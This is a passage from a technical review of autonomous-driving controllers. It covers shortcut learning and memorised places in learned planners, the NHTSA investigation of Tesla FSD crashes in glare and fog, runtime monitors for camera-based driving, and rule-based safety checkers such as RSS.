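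A conventional planner is less exposed to this kind of error growth. If the car is 20 cm to the right of the mapped path, the planner computes a correction from the measured offset, and the same formula works at 40 cm. But this protection depends on an accurate pose estimate, and it weakens if the planner is a network trained by imitation.

### The right action for the wrong reason

If a camera's view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, a network can reproduce the recorded driving almost perfectly by braking whenever the light is on. This works on the recordings because braking lasts for many video frames, so the light is already on in nearly every frame in which the driver is braking. On the road the rule is useless, because the light comes on only after the car has started to brake. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*,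 a 2026 work on learning from demonstrations, explains this failure in terms of a common cause, the road hazard, which makes the driver brake and so also turns on the light.

A learned controller can suffer from causal confusion, in which the network relies on a cue that accompanies the right action but does not cause it. In 2019, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine tested this in Atari video games by displaying the player's previous action on the screen. Networks trained on these screens had more information than networks trained on the ordinary ones, yet they played worse. De Haan and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance by using expert advice or trial play to work out which inputs the network should ignore.

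Current driving networks can rely on the car's own motion instead of the scene around it. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes part of the problem to designs that feed speed and acceleration straight into the planning stage, which lets the network bypass the scene. This shortcut predicts human driving well because a car that is slowing down usually keeps slowing down.

In an experiment at the engineering company Bosch, a planner relying on such cues scored nearly as well as it did with live camera images. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) took DrivoR, a camera-based planner, and replaced its current images with stored features from earlier drives past the same place. The planner then had information about the road layout and the car's own motion, but none about the current traffic or signals. It was tested on NAVSIM, where a planner proposes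 a path for the next four seconds of a recorded scene. NAVSIM's score out of 100 penalises collisions and leaving the road, and rewards progress and comfort. The planner scored 91.1 with memories, 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither.

The planner even stopped at red lights it could not detect. In most of the cases Löwens and colleagues examined, the human driver was already braking when the recording started, so the planner received a falling speed and continued the stop. The same approach did much worse in Bench2Drive, a simulator test in which the car starts from rest and has to deal with other traffic over a longer route. It scored 34.7 there, compared with 61.0 with cameras. The experiment shows that stopping at a red light is weak evidence that a planner responded to the light, but it does not prove that DrivoR ignores its cameras when it has them.

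*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases where a trained planner called SparseDrive relied on the wrong road users. It removed each detected road user in turn from the network's internal representation and measured how far the planned path moved. It separately estimated, from position, speed and object type, whether that road user could physically affect the car. On average, removing road users that could affect the car moved the plan 9.5 times as much as removing those that could not. In some individual frames, however, removing an irrelevant road user moved the plan as much as removing a relevant one, so a good average does not rule out the car braking for the wrong thing at a particular junction.

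The audit uses the network's own detections, so it cannot find reliance on something that the network does not represent as an object, such as a falling speed. Its physical test is also crude. It would count a parked ice-cream van outside the car's path as irrelevant, although a careful driver slows down for the children the van attracts.

Researchers have tried several remedies for shortcut learning. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) reports that ChauffeurNet sometimes withheld the car's past motion during training so that the network could not depend on it. It also describes a system that uses reinforcement learning in a realistic simulator, where a network that brakes for the wrong reason eventually receives a lower reward. None has removed the problem. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) calls shortcut learning an open challenge, including for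 planners built on models that process both images and language. Such a planner may describe the hazard correctly and drive better on a benchmark, but the improvement could come from patterns in the wording.

A hand-written planner cannot follow the dashboard light, because its specification does not include the light as an input. But the learned parts of a modular system can also rely on misleading cues. For example, a detector might recognise bicycles partly by the cycle lanes around them, and miss a bicycle on a motorway.

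### Recognising a place instead of perceiving it

The Gran Turismo agents may have stored their racetracks in their network weights. The evidence of such memorisation is much stronger for networks that work with real roads, and much of it comes from online mapping, where a network uses current sensor data to draw nearby lane lines, road edges and crossings without a stored map. A mapless car that relies on online mapping needs it to work on streets the car has never encountered.

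*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) examined the two datasets that researchers mostly use to train and test such networks. Both datasets separated training and test data by time but not by place, and the cars that recorded them drove the same streets repeatedly. In nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, more than 80% of the test samples lay within five metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, recorded in six American cities, the figure was about 42%. A network could therefore do well by recognising a building and recalling the road beside it, in effect locating itself on a memorised map.

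Lilja and colleagues re-split the data so that the training and test areas hardly overlapped, then retrained the networks. The score, out of 100, counts a predicted line as correct if it lies within a set distance of the real one, using thresholds between 0.5 and 1.5 m. The score of MapTRv2, a leading camera-based network, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. The smaller drop on Argoverse 2 suggests that networks can learn more general skills from a larger and more varied dataset.

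Two other results point to memorisation rather than new streets simply being harder. A network trained on the original division drew road edges that were completely hidden from its cameras, and a lane divider behind trucks and barriers. It used no earlier images, so it could not have seen them in a previous frame. Lilja and colleagues also trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from nuScenes, which raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the original division but by at most 0.7 points when the test areas were new.

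Unfamiliar streets also tend to have unfamiliar shapes. In *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping*, Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026) found a correlation of 0.72 between a test scene's distance from the nearest training scene and how much its road layout differed from those in training. To separate the two effects, they compared nearby and distant scenes whose layouts were equally familiar, so that any remaining loss in performance reflected memory of the place. They also compared distant scenes with increasingly unusual layouts to isolate dependence on familiar shapes. Adding more drives along the same roads helps with neither problem. Removing such repetition made the training set smaller and improved performance.

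Later mapping systems still perform worse outside their training area. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026), which combines data from the car's sensors with aerial images, was tested on mapping a 100 by 50 m area and scored 90.1 inside its training area and 39.3 outside it. Only 202 samples lay fully outside, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Researchers have begun to change their tests to account for this problem, and *MapLightning* (2026) uses Lilja and colleagues' split of training and test data by default.

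Memorised places may also affect driving, which matters more for safety. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes lay within four metres of a training scene. They trained one version of each planner on the original data and another on geographically separate data, then tested both on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither version had trained on. Three planners that use sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when trained on the geographically separate data. A planner with no view of the road scored 1.5 points lower, which gives a rough idea of how much of the drop came from other differences in the training data.

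The pattern of losses is more persuasive than the averages. For DiffusionDrive, a planner that uses cameras and lidar, the gap was 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed within five metres in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. The share of scenes in which it scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%, and plans that left the road accounted for much of the loss. The gap did not close when Poh and colleagues stopped training two of the planners to draw maps, so a network can evidently memorise places without any map in its training.

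Three months earlier, Löwens and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, that memorised places were unlikely to be the main explanation for DrivoR's performance. When they removed Pittsburgh from its training data and tested it there, its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. Their test used a later version of NAVSIM, in which some scenes are artificial views from positions the recording car never occupied. Poh and colleagues also left out Pittsburgh but used the original recordings and two other planners, which lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities.

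On recorded scenes, the evidence from Poh and colleagues is stronger, because they compared planners on identical scenes and found the loss where one would expect it if the planners relied on memory. DrivoR also lost 3.4 points in their main comparison, although they trained it only once on each dataset. Their results don't show whether the effect persists in artificial views or how much it affects actual driving.

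A robotaxi that works in one city might drive better for having memorised its junctions, as human drivers do, but nobody can check whether the memorised layout is up to date. In one scene, Poh and colleagues found that networks that had memorised the place reproduced its stored labels even where the cameras suggested something else. This improved the networks' scores because the test counted those labels as correct. If a road crew had since changed the junction, the same behaviour could guide the car along a lane that no longer existed.

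### Finding the fault and repairing it

The table compares typical faults. "None by default" means that developers would have to add a separate check.

| Fault | Where it starts | Signal inside the car | How it spreads | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread traffic light in a modular car | Perception | Only if another source disagrees | Through prediction and planning | Improve the detector and retest what depends on it |
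| Outdated HD map | Map data | Only if sensors check the map's contents | To every car that uses the map | Correct the map entry |
| Compounding error | A small steering mistake | None by default | Over time, as the car leaves familiar situations | Train on recoveries |
| Causal confusion | Patterns in the training data | None by default | Into situations where the cue and the cause separate | Break the pattern in training, or block the cue |
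| Memorised place | Repeated training drives | None by default | To streets that are new or have changed | Train on more varied places |

In a modular pipeline, correcting a stop line in the HD map changes how cars behave at that junction but not how they respond to pedestrians. Other repairs are less isolated. If the old detector placed vehicles too close, the planner may have been tuned to compensate, and a more accurate detector would then make the car accept smaller gaps. Even then, engineers know to examine the interface between the detector and the planner.

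An end-to-end network uses many of the same weights for different situations, so further training on left turns can also change how it handles right turns. Developers can sometimes avoid retraining by blocking an input. While the planner was running, Guo and colleagues removed the objects that their audit had flagged from its input. In an artificial test where they knew which objects mattered, the audit achieved an F1 score of 0.92, where 1 means no false alarms or misses. The next-best method that required no training scored 0.50. This repair requires a network that represents road users separately, and one that maps pixels directly to steering may not.

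### Head-to-head tests

Few studies directly compare the two designs. Kapse, published in October 2026, reviews existing literature and reports no new driving results, although its title describes it as a comparison. It proposes twelve yes-or-no questions to help engineers choose a design, covering safety and regulation, the driving environment, the available data and computing power, and the intended use. When Kapse applied the questions to ten systems built between 1989 and 2023, the answers matched the actual design in seven cases, some only partly. This tests whether the questions can reproduce engineers' past choices, but it cannot establish whether those choices were safe or whether another design would have crashed less often.

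Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran both designs on the same small physical car. The study mainly compared simulation with real tests, but the real runs also allow a comparison of the designs. The end-to-end network, trained on 50 laps in one room with obstacles in various places, turned camera images into driving commands. The modular system detected obstacles with a lidar-type depth sensor, then planned and followed a path around them. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

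| Real-world test | End-to-end failures | Modular failures |
|---|---|---|
| Training room, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Training room, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 |
| Different room and track | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The results fit the weaknesses of each design. In the unfamiliar room, the end-to-end car left the track every time, after covering 37% of it on average. In the harder test in the training room, the modular car hit an obstacle twice and left its lane twice. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave its planner the obstacles' true positions, the car completed all eight runs, which traced the fault to perception. They could not do the same with the end-to-end network because it has no separate perception stage to replace.

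However, the comparison was not fair. The cars used different sensors, and a change of room alters a camera image far more than it alters the distance to an obstacle. Motion-capture cameras around the track gave the modular car its position to within a millimetre, so the test excluded every localisation failure that a real modular car can have. The end-to-end network had the advantage of training in the room where it did well. The numbers are also small. If both cars had been equally likely to fail in the harder test, the modular car would still have had all four failures about one time in ten. The study is a good demonstration of how the two designs fail, but it provides little evidence of how often either would fail on a road.

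Löwens and colleagues report NAVSIM results that allow another partial comparison. They include PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that is given the true positions of other road users and an accurate map. PDM-Closed scored 89.1 and the camera-based DrivoR scored 93.7, but PDM-Closed ranked above DrivoR in the later version of the test, so the order depends on the test. PDM-Closed's perfect inputs also exclude the perception and localisation errors that a complete modular car would have to handle.

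Commercial fleets don't yet provide a controlled comparison either. Tesla and Waymo both began carrying passengers in Austin in 2025, but Tesla's cars started with a safety driver in the passenger seat, as Nebot and Berrio Perez describe. Any difference in the two fleets' crash rates would reflect that supervision, the different sensors and the choice of streets as well as the software. Even a matched comparison would not test a learned controller against a classical pipeline, because Waymo no longer uses one.

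## Can the controller tell when it no longer sees well enough to drive?

A network that drives from camera images will output a trajectory for any image, even one that shows only white fog. A car that relies on its cameras therefore needs to detect when they no longer show enough of the road, much as a car that relies on its pose needs a protection level. US regulators have been investigating since October 2024 whether Tesla's cars can do this.

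### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, identified four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust while using Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's supervised driving software (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). One of the cars killed a pedestrian.

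That crash happened on an Arizona highway in November 2023. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that a Tesla travelling at high speed in strong glare hit a 71-year-old woman who had left her car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident (*特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解*, 2026). Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the parties have since settled on undisclosed terms.

FSD relies only on cameras to view the road. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. NHTSA's investigation now centres on this software. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which Electrek describes as the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall. By then, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*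 (2026), the case covered about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, which had killed one person and injured another. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of the same kind, and in each of them FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The monitor that should have noticed the poor view therefore failed at the same time as the controller.

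Tesla started work on an improved detection system on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it when it upgraded the case. In April 2025, Tesla said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras, and NHTSA has since asked for the tests behind that statement.

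There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period. The investigation is good evidence that this failure occurs on public roads, but it does not show how often. There is no figure for how far these cars have driven in glare or fog, so the crashes cannot be turned into a rate or compared with those of human drivers, whom glare also blinds.

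### What NHTSA wants to know

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, contains 24 requests, several of which would be useful to anyone assessing a camera-based car.

| Evidence requested | What an assessor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | The highest speed from which the car can still stop |
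| Accuracy of relative speed in the same conditions | Whether the car can judge how fast it is closing on the vehicle ahead |
| Time from an obscured view to recognition, to alert and to disengagement | How far the car travels before anyone can act |
| Conditions that the system cannot recognise | Where the driver will get no warning at all |
| Numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences, with the threshold used | How the developer traded misses against false alarms |
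| Numbers of training and test examples with fog, glare or dust | Whether the detector learned from these conditions and whether anyone tested it in them |

A simple calculation shows why the times and distances matter. A car travelling at speed *v* that begins to brake after a delay *t*, with deceleration *a*, needs a distance of

*D* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

to stop. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s². If the software takes two seconds to recognise the glare and issue an alert, and the driver takes another 1.5 seconds to respond, the car covers 105 m before braking begins and needs 180 m in total. An alert that arrives just before the impact is useless.

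Now suppose the car brakes by itself half a second after detecting a stopped vehicle, but glare has cut its detection range to 60 m. It can stop in time only if it is travelling at 24 m/s (86 km/h) or less. A cautious controller could slow to that speed, but only if it detects that its range has fallen to 60 m. If it still uses its clear-weather range, it will continue at 30 m/s.

In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA also asks for any studies of how this affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene, and whether updates that reduced false braking in poor visibility led to more missed detections. A system with fewer alarms is more pleasant to use, and developers can get one simply by raising the alarm threshold.

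Warnings matter more if drivers misunderstand what the software can do. In its first letter in the case, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA suggested that drivers in the original four crashes may not have known that they were responsible for choosing suitable conditions (the ODD). In its July letter, NHTSA quotes a post by Elon Musk, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether it is accurate.

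An internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" drew the most attention. NHTSA considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and has asked for all related tests and messages. Electrek reads the request as aimed at the decision to remove radar. The document is not public, and Tesla had asked NHTSA in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) to keep marked parts of Tesla's first reply confidential. It is too early to conclude from the title that Tesla's engineers thought the cars needed radar.

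Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on the individual crashes, the design of the alerts and "Radar Saves Us". The answers on detection range and timing were still due in August. As of early December 2026, neither Tesla's answers nor any decision to close the case or seek a recall had become public.

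### When no driver can take over

The investigation covers only the versions of FSD that a driver supervises. If the monitor in those cars fails to give a warning, the driver may still notice the hazard, though sun glare may affect the driver's view too. This protection weakens as drivers come to trust the software. In a 2025 e-mail to Tesla, Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, worried that a feature promoting FSD to drowsy drivers would encourage them to rely too heavily on it.

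Some Teslas no longer have this protection. On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no fixed steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin. NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla certified the cars against federal standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026), which is a separate question from how well they detect poor visibility.

A driverless car has no driver to alert when visibility is bad, so it has to slow down, pull over or stop while its cameras still show enough of the road to do so. The alarm therefore has to come earlier than in a supervised car. Stopping is itself risky, because a car standing in a live lane in fog is hard for following drivers to see. False alarms are also more disruptive, since a needless stop blocks a road, whereas a needless alert annoys a driver, who may start to ignore later ones.

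Suppose a monitor checks ten plans a second, or 36,000 an hour. If it wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones, it raises about 1,800 false alarms an hour. These would probably come in clusters, because successive images are so alike, but no robotaxi could stop that often. Developers can raise the threshold until the false alarms become tolerable, but the monitor will then miss more real failures. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without its false alarm rate.

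### Disagreement and unfamiliarity

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train for the same task from different random starting points. On images like those in the training data, the networks give similar answers. On unfamiliar images nothing in their training made them agree, so their answers tend to spread out. If *M* networks estimate the distance to the oncoming van as *d*₁ to *d*ₘ, with an average of *d̄*, the software can measure the spread as

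*s*² = Σ(*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)²/(*M* − 1)

and raise an alarm when *s* is too large. Five estimates of 39, 40, 40, 40 and 41 m give a spread of 0.7 m. Estimates of 25, 35, 40, 40 and 60 m have the same average but a spread of 12.7 m, which is a good reason not to start the turn.

In 2024, Ruben Grewal, Paolo Tonella and Andrea Stocco tested ensembles in a driving simulator and found that they detected most failures without any false alarms. The result is encouraging, but the simulator was simple and the task was to keep to a track, which is much easier than driving through a busy junction in fog.

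The networks in an ensemble usually learn from the same recordings and receive the same camera images, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If glare hides a pedestrian completely, for example, all five networks may report that the crossing is empty. If each network's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two networks have a correlation of ρ, the expected value of *s*² is only (1 − ρ)σ². With a typical error of 5 m and a correlation of 0.9, the spread would be about 1.6 m. Adding more networks does not help, because the error they share does not increase the spread.

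An out-of-distribution score measures how unlike the training data an input is. A simple version for a network that sorts images into classes uses the network's own confidence. The network gives each class a raw score *z*ᵢ and converts these into numbers that add up to one:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ)/Σ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If the largest *p*ᵢ is low, the software treats the image as unfamiliar. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed this as a baseline in 2017. Other scores use the network's internal features, which are the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. If the features of the training images have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the distance of a new image's features *f* from them is

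*D*² = (*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ)

which counts a deviation as large if the training images rarely varied in that direction.

A well-known 2018 comparison by Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant used small photographs of everyday objects rather than driving scenes. With the threshold set to reject 5% of familiar images by mistake, the baseline missed 34.7% of the unfamiliar ones. Their method, which slightly alters the image and rescales the raw scores, missed 4.3%, but they had tuned it on other images of the same unfamiliar kinds. A developer with plenty of fog images can tune the method for fog in the same way, but not for a condition that nobody thought to collect images of.

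A more basic problem is that an image can resemble the training data and still hide something the controller needs to see. The network may have trained on thousands of images with a low sun, so another one gets a reassuring score even if glare hides a stopped lorry. Conversely, a street lined with unusual decorations may be quite unlike the training data but easy to drive along.

### Rebuilding the camera image

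An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. Developers train it on ordinary driving, so it learns to rebuild ordinary scenes well. A large difference between the original and the rebuilt image, called the reconstruction error, suggests that the scene is unusual. SelfOracle, a monitor from 2020, uses this error to predict that a driving network is about to fail.

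In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) adapted SelfOracle as a baseline for their own monitor. They trained two versions, each with a different autoencoder, on about 126,000 images from a simulator that reconstructs real drives, and set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of normal images should exceed it. They tested both on 100 trajectories planned by a driving model, nine of which human annotators had judged unsafe. The version with the simpler autoencoder missed six of the nine and raised false alarms on 16 of the 91 safe trajectories (18%). The other version missed all nine and raised three false alarms. On a separate set of 15 unsafe trajectories from hazardous scenes, the simpler version missed 14 and the other missed 13.

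Those results are poor, but the test put the method at a disadvantage. A plan can be unsafe on an ordinary-looking street, and an autoencoder that receives only the image cannot detect that. The simulator also produces flawed images when the car leaves the recorded path, which raises the reconstruction error for reasons unrelated to the real road. Yu and colleagues describe the baseline as a simple reference point and note that it may perform differently in its original setting.

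Fog is a particular problem for reconstruction because it removes detail, and a smooth grey image is easy to rebuild. The error may therefore fall as the view gets worse. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar effect in networks that estimate how probable an image is. Networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they had trained on. A developer can add fog to the tests and adjust the monitor, but the basic score measures how hard an image is to rebuild, not how much of the road it shows.

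### Comparing the stated reasoning with the trajectory

Some recent driving models, called vision-language-action models, take in images and text and output a short explanation with each trajectory. If the explanation describes a stop but the trajectory continues through the junction, something has gone wrong, and software can detect the mismatch without knowing which is right.

Yu and colleagues tested this on Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from Nvidia that plans 6.4 seconds ahead. They first checked 150 explanations and found a third unreliable, usually because they cited something the camera images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. The explanations were reliable in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping but in only 16 of 42 lane changes. Among the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the trajectory. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared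 with two of the 74 that matched, so a mismatch is a warning sign, although most mismatches were harmless.

Yu and colleagues' monitor gives the explanation and the trajectory to a second model, which scores how well they agree. The second model often misjudges this when it receives the trajectory only as coordinates. In one scene, the explanation described a nudge to the left around a rubbish bin, while the trajectory ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading. The lane curved right, and the car had moved left relative to it. Yu and colleagues therefore also gave the second model each point's distance from the lane centre. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the second model, this reduced the missed mismatches from eight to five and the false alarms from 15 to four.

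| Second model, with lane information | Mismatches missed (of 26) | False alarms on matching plans (of 74) | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 4 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 3 | 22 | 0.10 s |

Alpamayo makes a new plan every tenth of a second. Only Jev, which returns a probability for each possible score instead of writing out an answer, is nearly fast enough to check every plan, and it raises the most false alarms. Checking every plan may be unnecessary, since successive plans overlap. Waiting for two mismatches in a row before raising an alarm reduces false alarms. With Qwen, this raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

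When measured against safety instead of consistency, the version with Opus 5.5 missed two of the nine unsafe trajectories and raised false alarms on 18 of the 91 safe ones. That is much better than the autoencoders' results, though nine cases are very few. In the 15 hazardous scenes, it missed eight. Yu and colleagues ran the check on recorded plans, so they did not test whether acting on an alarm, for instance by letting other software override the controller, would make driving safer.

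This monitor is awkward to use in a car without localisation, because its lane information comes from an HD map and it uses the car's pose to find the right lane on that map. A developer who removed the map and localisation from the controller would have to bring them back for the monitor, or rely on lanes the car detects with the same cameras that the monitor is supposed to check.

The published accuracy also depends on annotators first removing unreliable explanations, which nobody can do while the car is moving. Eight of the 17 unsafe trajectories in the full set of 150 came with an explanation that the annotators had rejected, so the main test left them out. Changes in the explanation might serve as a signal. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Abhinaw Priyadershi and Jelena Frtunikj disturbed the sensor inputs of an earlier Alpamayo model. Its trajectories deviated 5.3 times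 as much when the explanation also changed as when it stayed the same. However, a car in fog has no clear image of the same moment against which to check for such a change.

The explanation and the trajectory are also most likely to be wrong in the same way in fog, because the model produces both from the same images. If fog hides a stopped lorry, the model may generate an explanation that the car is keeping its speed because the lane ahead is clear, and a trajectory that keeps that speed. Because the two agree, the monitor does not raise an alarm.

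## Can independent checks contain a learned controller's errors?

A complex controller can propose a trajectory for a simpler checker to accept or reject, with a fallback that brings the car to a safe state after a rejection. For example, if fog hides a lorry from the cameras, radar might still detect it. The checker could compare the planned trajectory with the radar echo and reject the plan, even if the controller's explanation agreed with the trajectory. This design is appealing for safety assurance because engineers don't have to explain the network's inner workings, although they do have to show that the checker catches dangerous plans and that the fallback works.

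### One planning cycle

Suppose the car is waiting to turn left, and an oncoming van is 60 m away and travelling at 15 m/s. The network uses the latest camera images to propose a trajectory that starts the turn now and clears the van's lane in 3.6 seconds.

The checker receives this trajectory along with the positions and speeds of the van and the pedestrian, ideally from sensors and software that the network does not use. It calculates where each road user could be over the next few seconds. If the checker assumes the van keeps a constant speed, the van needs 4 seconds to arrive and the plan passes. If it allows for the van accelerating at 2 m/s², the van could arrive in 3.3 seconds and the plan fails. The checker also tests whether the car can physically follow the trajectory and whether the trajectory stays on the road.

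If the plan passes every test, the control layer carries out the first tenth of a second of it, and the cycle starts again with new images. If the plan fails any test, the fallback takes over, which here means the car keeps waiting. Stopping halfway through the turn would leave the car in the van's lane, so the checker must establish before the turn begins that the car can finish it or stop somewhere safe.

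*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) recommends a deterministic, transparent checker that does not fail for the same reasons as the controller. If the checker fails, the car should enter a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as being stopped at the roadside. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that using machine learning in the checker's tests may make the checker's behaviour unverifiable, which would make this approach much less appealing.

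### A rule for following distance

The best-known rules for such a checker are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) expresses five principles of careful driving mathematically: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

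For a car travelling at speed *v*₁ behind another at speed *v*₂, the smallest safe gap is

*d* = *v*₁ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*₁ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *v*₂²/(2*B*)

or zero if the result is negative. Here ρ is the rear car's response time, *a* is the most it might accelerate during that time, *b* is the braking it will then apply at the least, and *B* is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third its braking distance, and the last the front car's braking distance.

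Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². Then

*d* = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m

or about two seconds of driving. These values are only an illustration, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them.

The calculation covers the worst case because the rear car brakes more gently than the front one. Once their speeds are equal, the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped, so checking that some gap remains at the end is enough. A car that brakes as required whenever the gap becomes unsafe will not hit the car in front, as long as the car in front doesn't reverse or brake harder than *B*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that the rule prevents collisions along the direction of travel in a mathematical model of the cars' motion.

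The proof depends on the assumed values. If the car ahead can actually brake at 10 m/s², the safe gap is 45.4 m and a car following at 41 m has no guarantee. Assuming a very large *B* would avoid this problem, but the following car would then have to stay about 65 m back, as if the car ahead could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that traffic could not flow normally with such gaps.

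RSS is also meant to ensure only that the car does not cause a crash, so a car that complies with it can still be in crashes for which someone else is responsible under the rules. For example, a car with a green light may keep its speed when a pedestrian is waiting at a red signal. If the pedestrian then steps out too late for the car to stop, the car has still complied with RSS. An estimate of how many people the car will injure has to include such crashes.

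### What the checker needs to perceive

The following-distance rule needs the car's own speed, which wheel sensors provide, and the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, which radar can measure. Errors in these inputs cause errors in the required gap. If the car ahead is travelling at 15 m/s but the checker receives 20 m/s, it requires a gap of 40 m when 51 m is necessary.

The checker also needs the lane geometry. RSS expresses positions as a distance along the lane and a fraction of the lane's width, so that the rules work on bends. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show why this matters with the example of a car stopped 150 m ahead. A position error of 5 m is only about 3% of the distance, but it can place the stopped car at the side of the road when it is in the lane. A car approaching at 30 m/s would have to start braking immediately at 3 m/s² to stop in time if the stopped car is in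 the lane, but would not have to react if it is at the side of the road.

These are all positions relative to the car, so in principle the checker can work without knowing the car's pose on an HD map. But the checker needs much of the perception that an end-to-end controller was supposed to make unnecessary. Developers have to build software that detects vehicles, pedestrians and lanes, and test how accurately it does so.

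The checker needs more information at junctions. For the left turn, it needs the colour of the signal, the rules of priority and the path of the oncoming lane, some of which may be beyond the cameras' range. It must also identify areas the sensors can't reach, because RSS assumes that a hidden stretch of road may contain a vehicle travelling at any reasonable speed. An HD map makes several of these tasks much easier, but using one brings back the need for precise localisation.

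### Four systems that filter or repair plans

Guan and colleagues list runtime safety assurance as an open problem in end-to-end driving. Four systems from 2026 add checks to existing planners without rebuilding them.

In *DriveSafer*, Sural and Rajkumar (2026) retrain a planner with penalties for unsafe paths and then check its output. Their software makes small variations of the planned path, such as a 5% change in heading or speed. It scores each variation using a map and the predicted positions of other road users, and picks the safest.

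*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes CLRE, which uses numerical optimisation to produce several improved versions of a plan. It discards any that would bring the car within 5 cm of another road user's predicted position. A forward radar sets a separate speed limit.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) presents a rule-based checker with its own detection software. If the checker rejects the controller's output, a vision-language model chooses a manoeuvre such as braking, reversing or steering around an obstacle, and the manoeuvre has to pass the same checks.

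*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) describes a "dual-process" design from the Dutch research organisation TNO and Radboud University. The system calculates a risk score for each plan from distances, traffic rules and social norms. If the score exceeds a threshold, a conventional planner takes over from the network.

| System | Planner and test | Result without and with the system | Remaining failures |
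|---|---|---|---|
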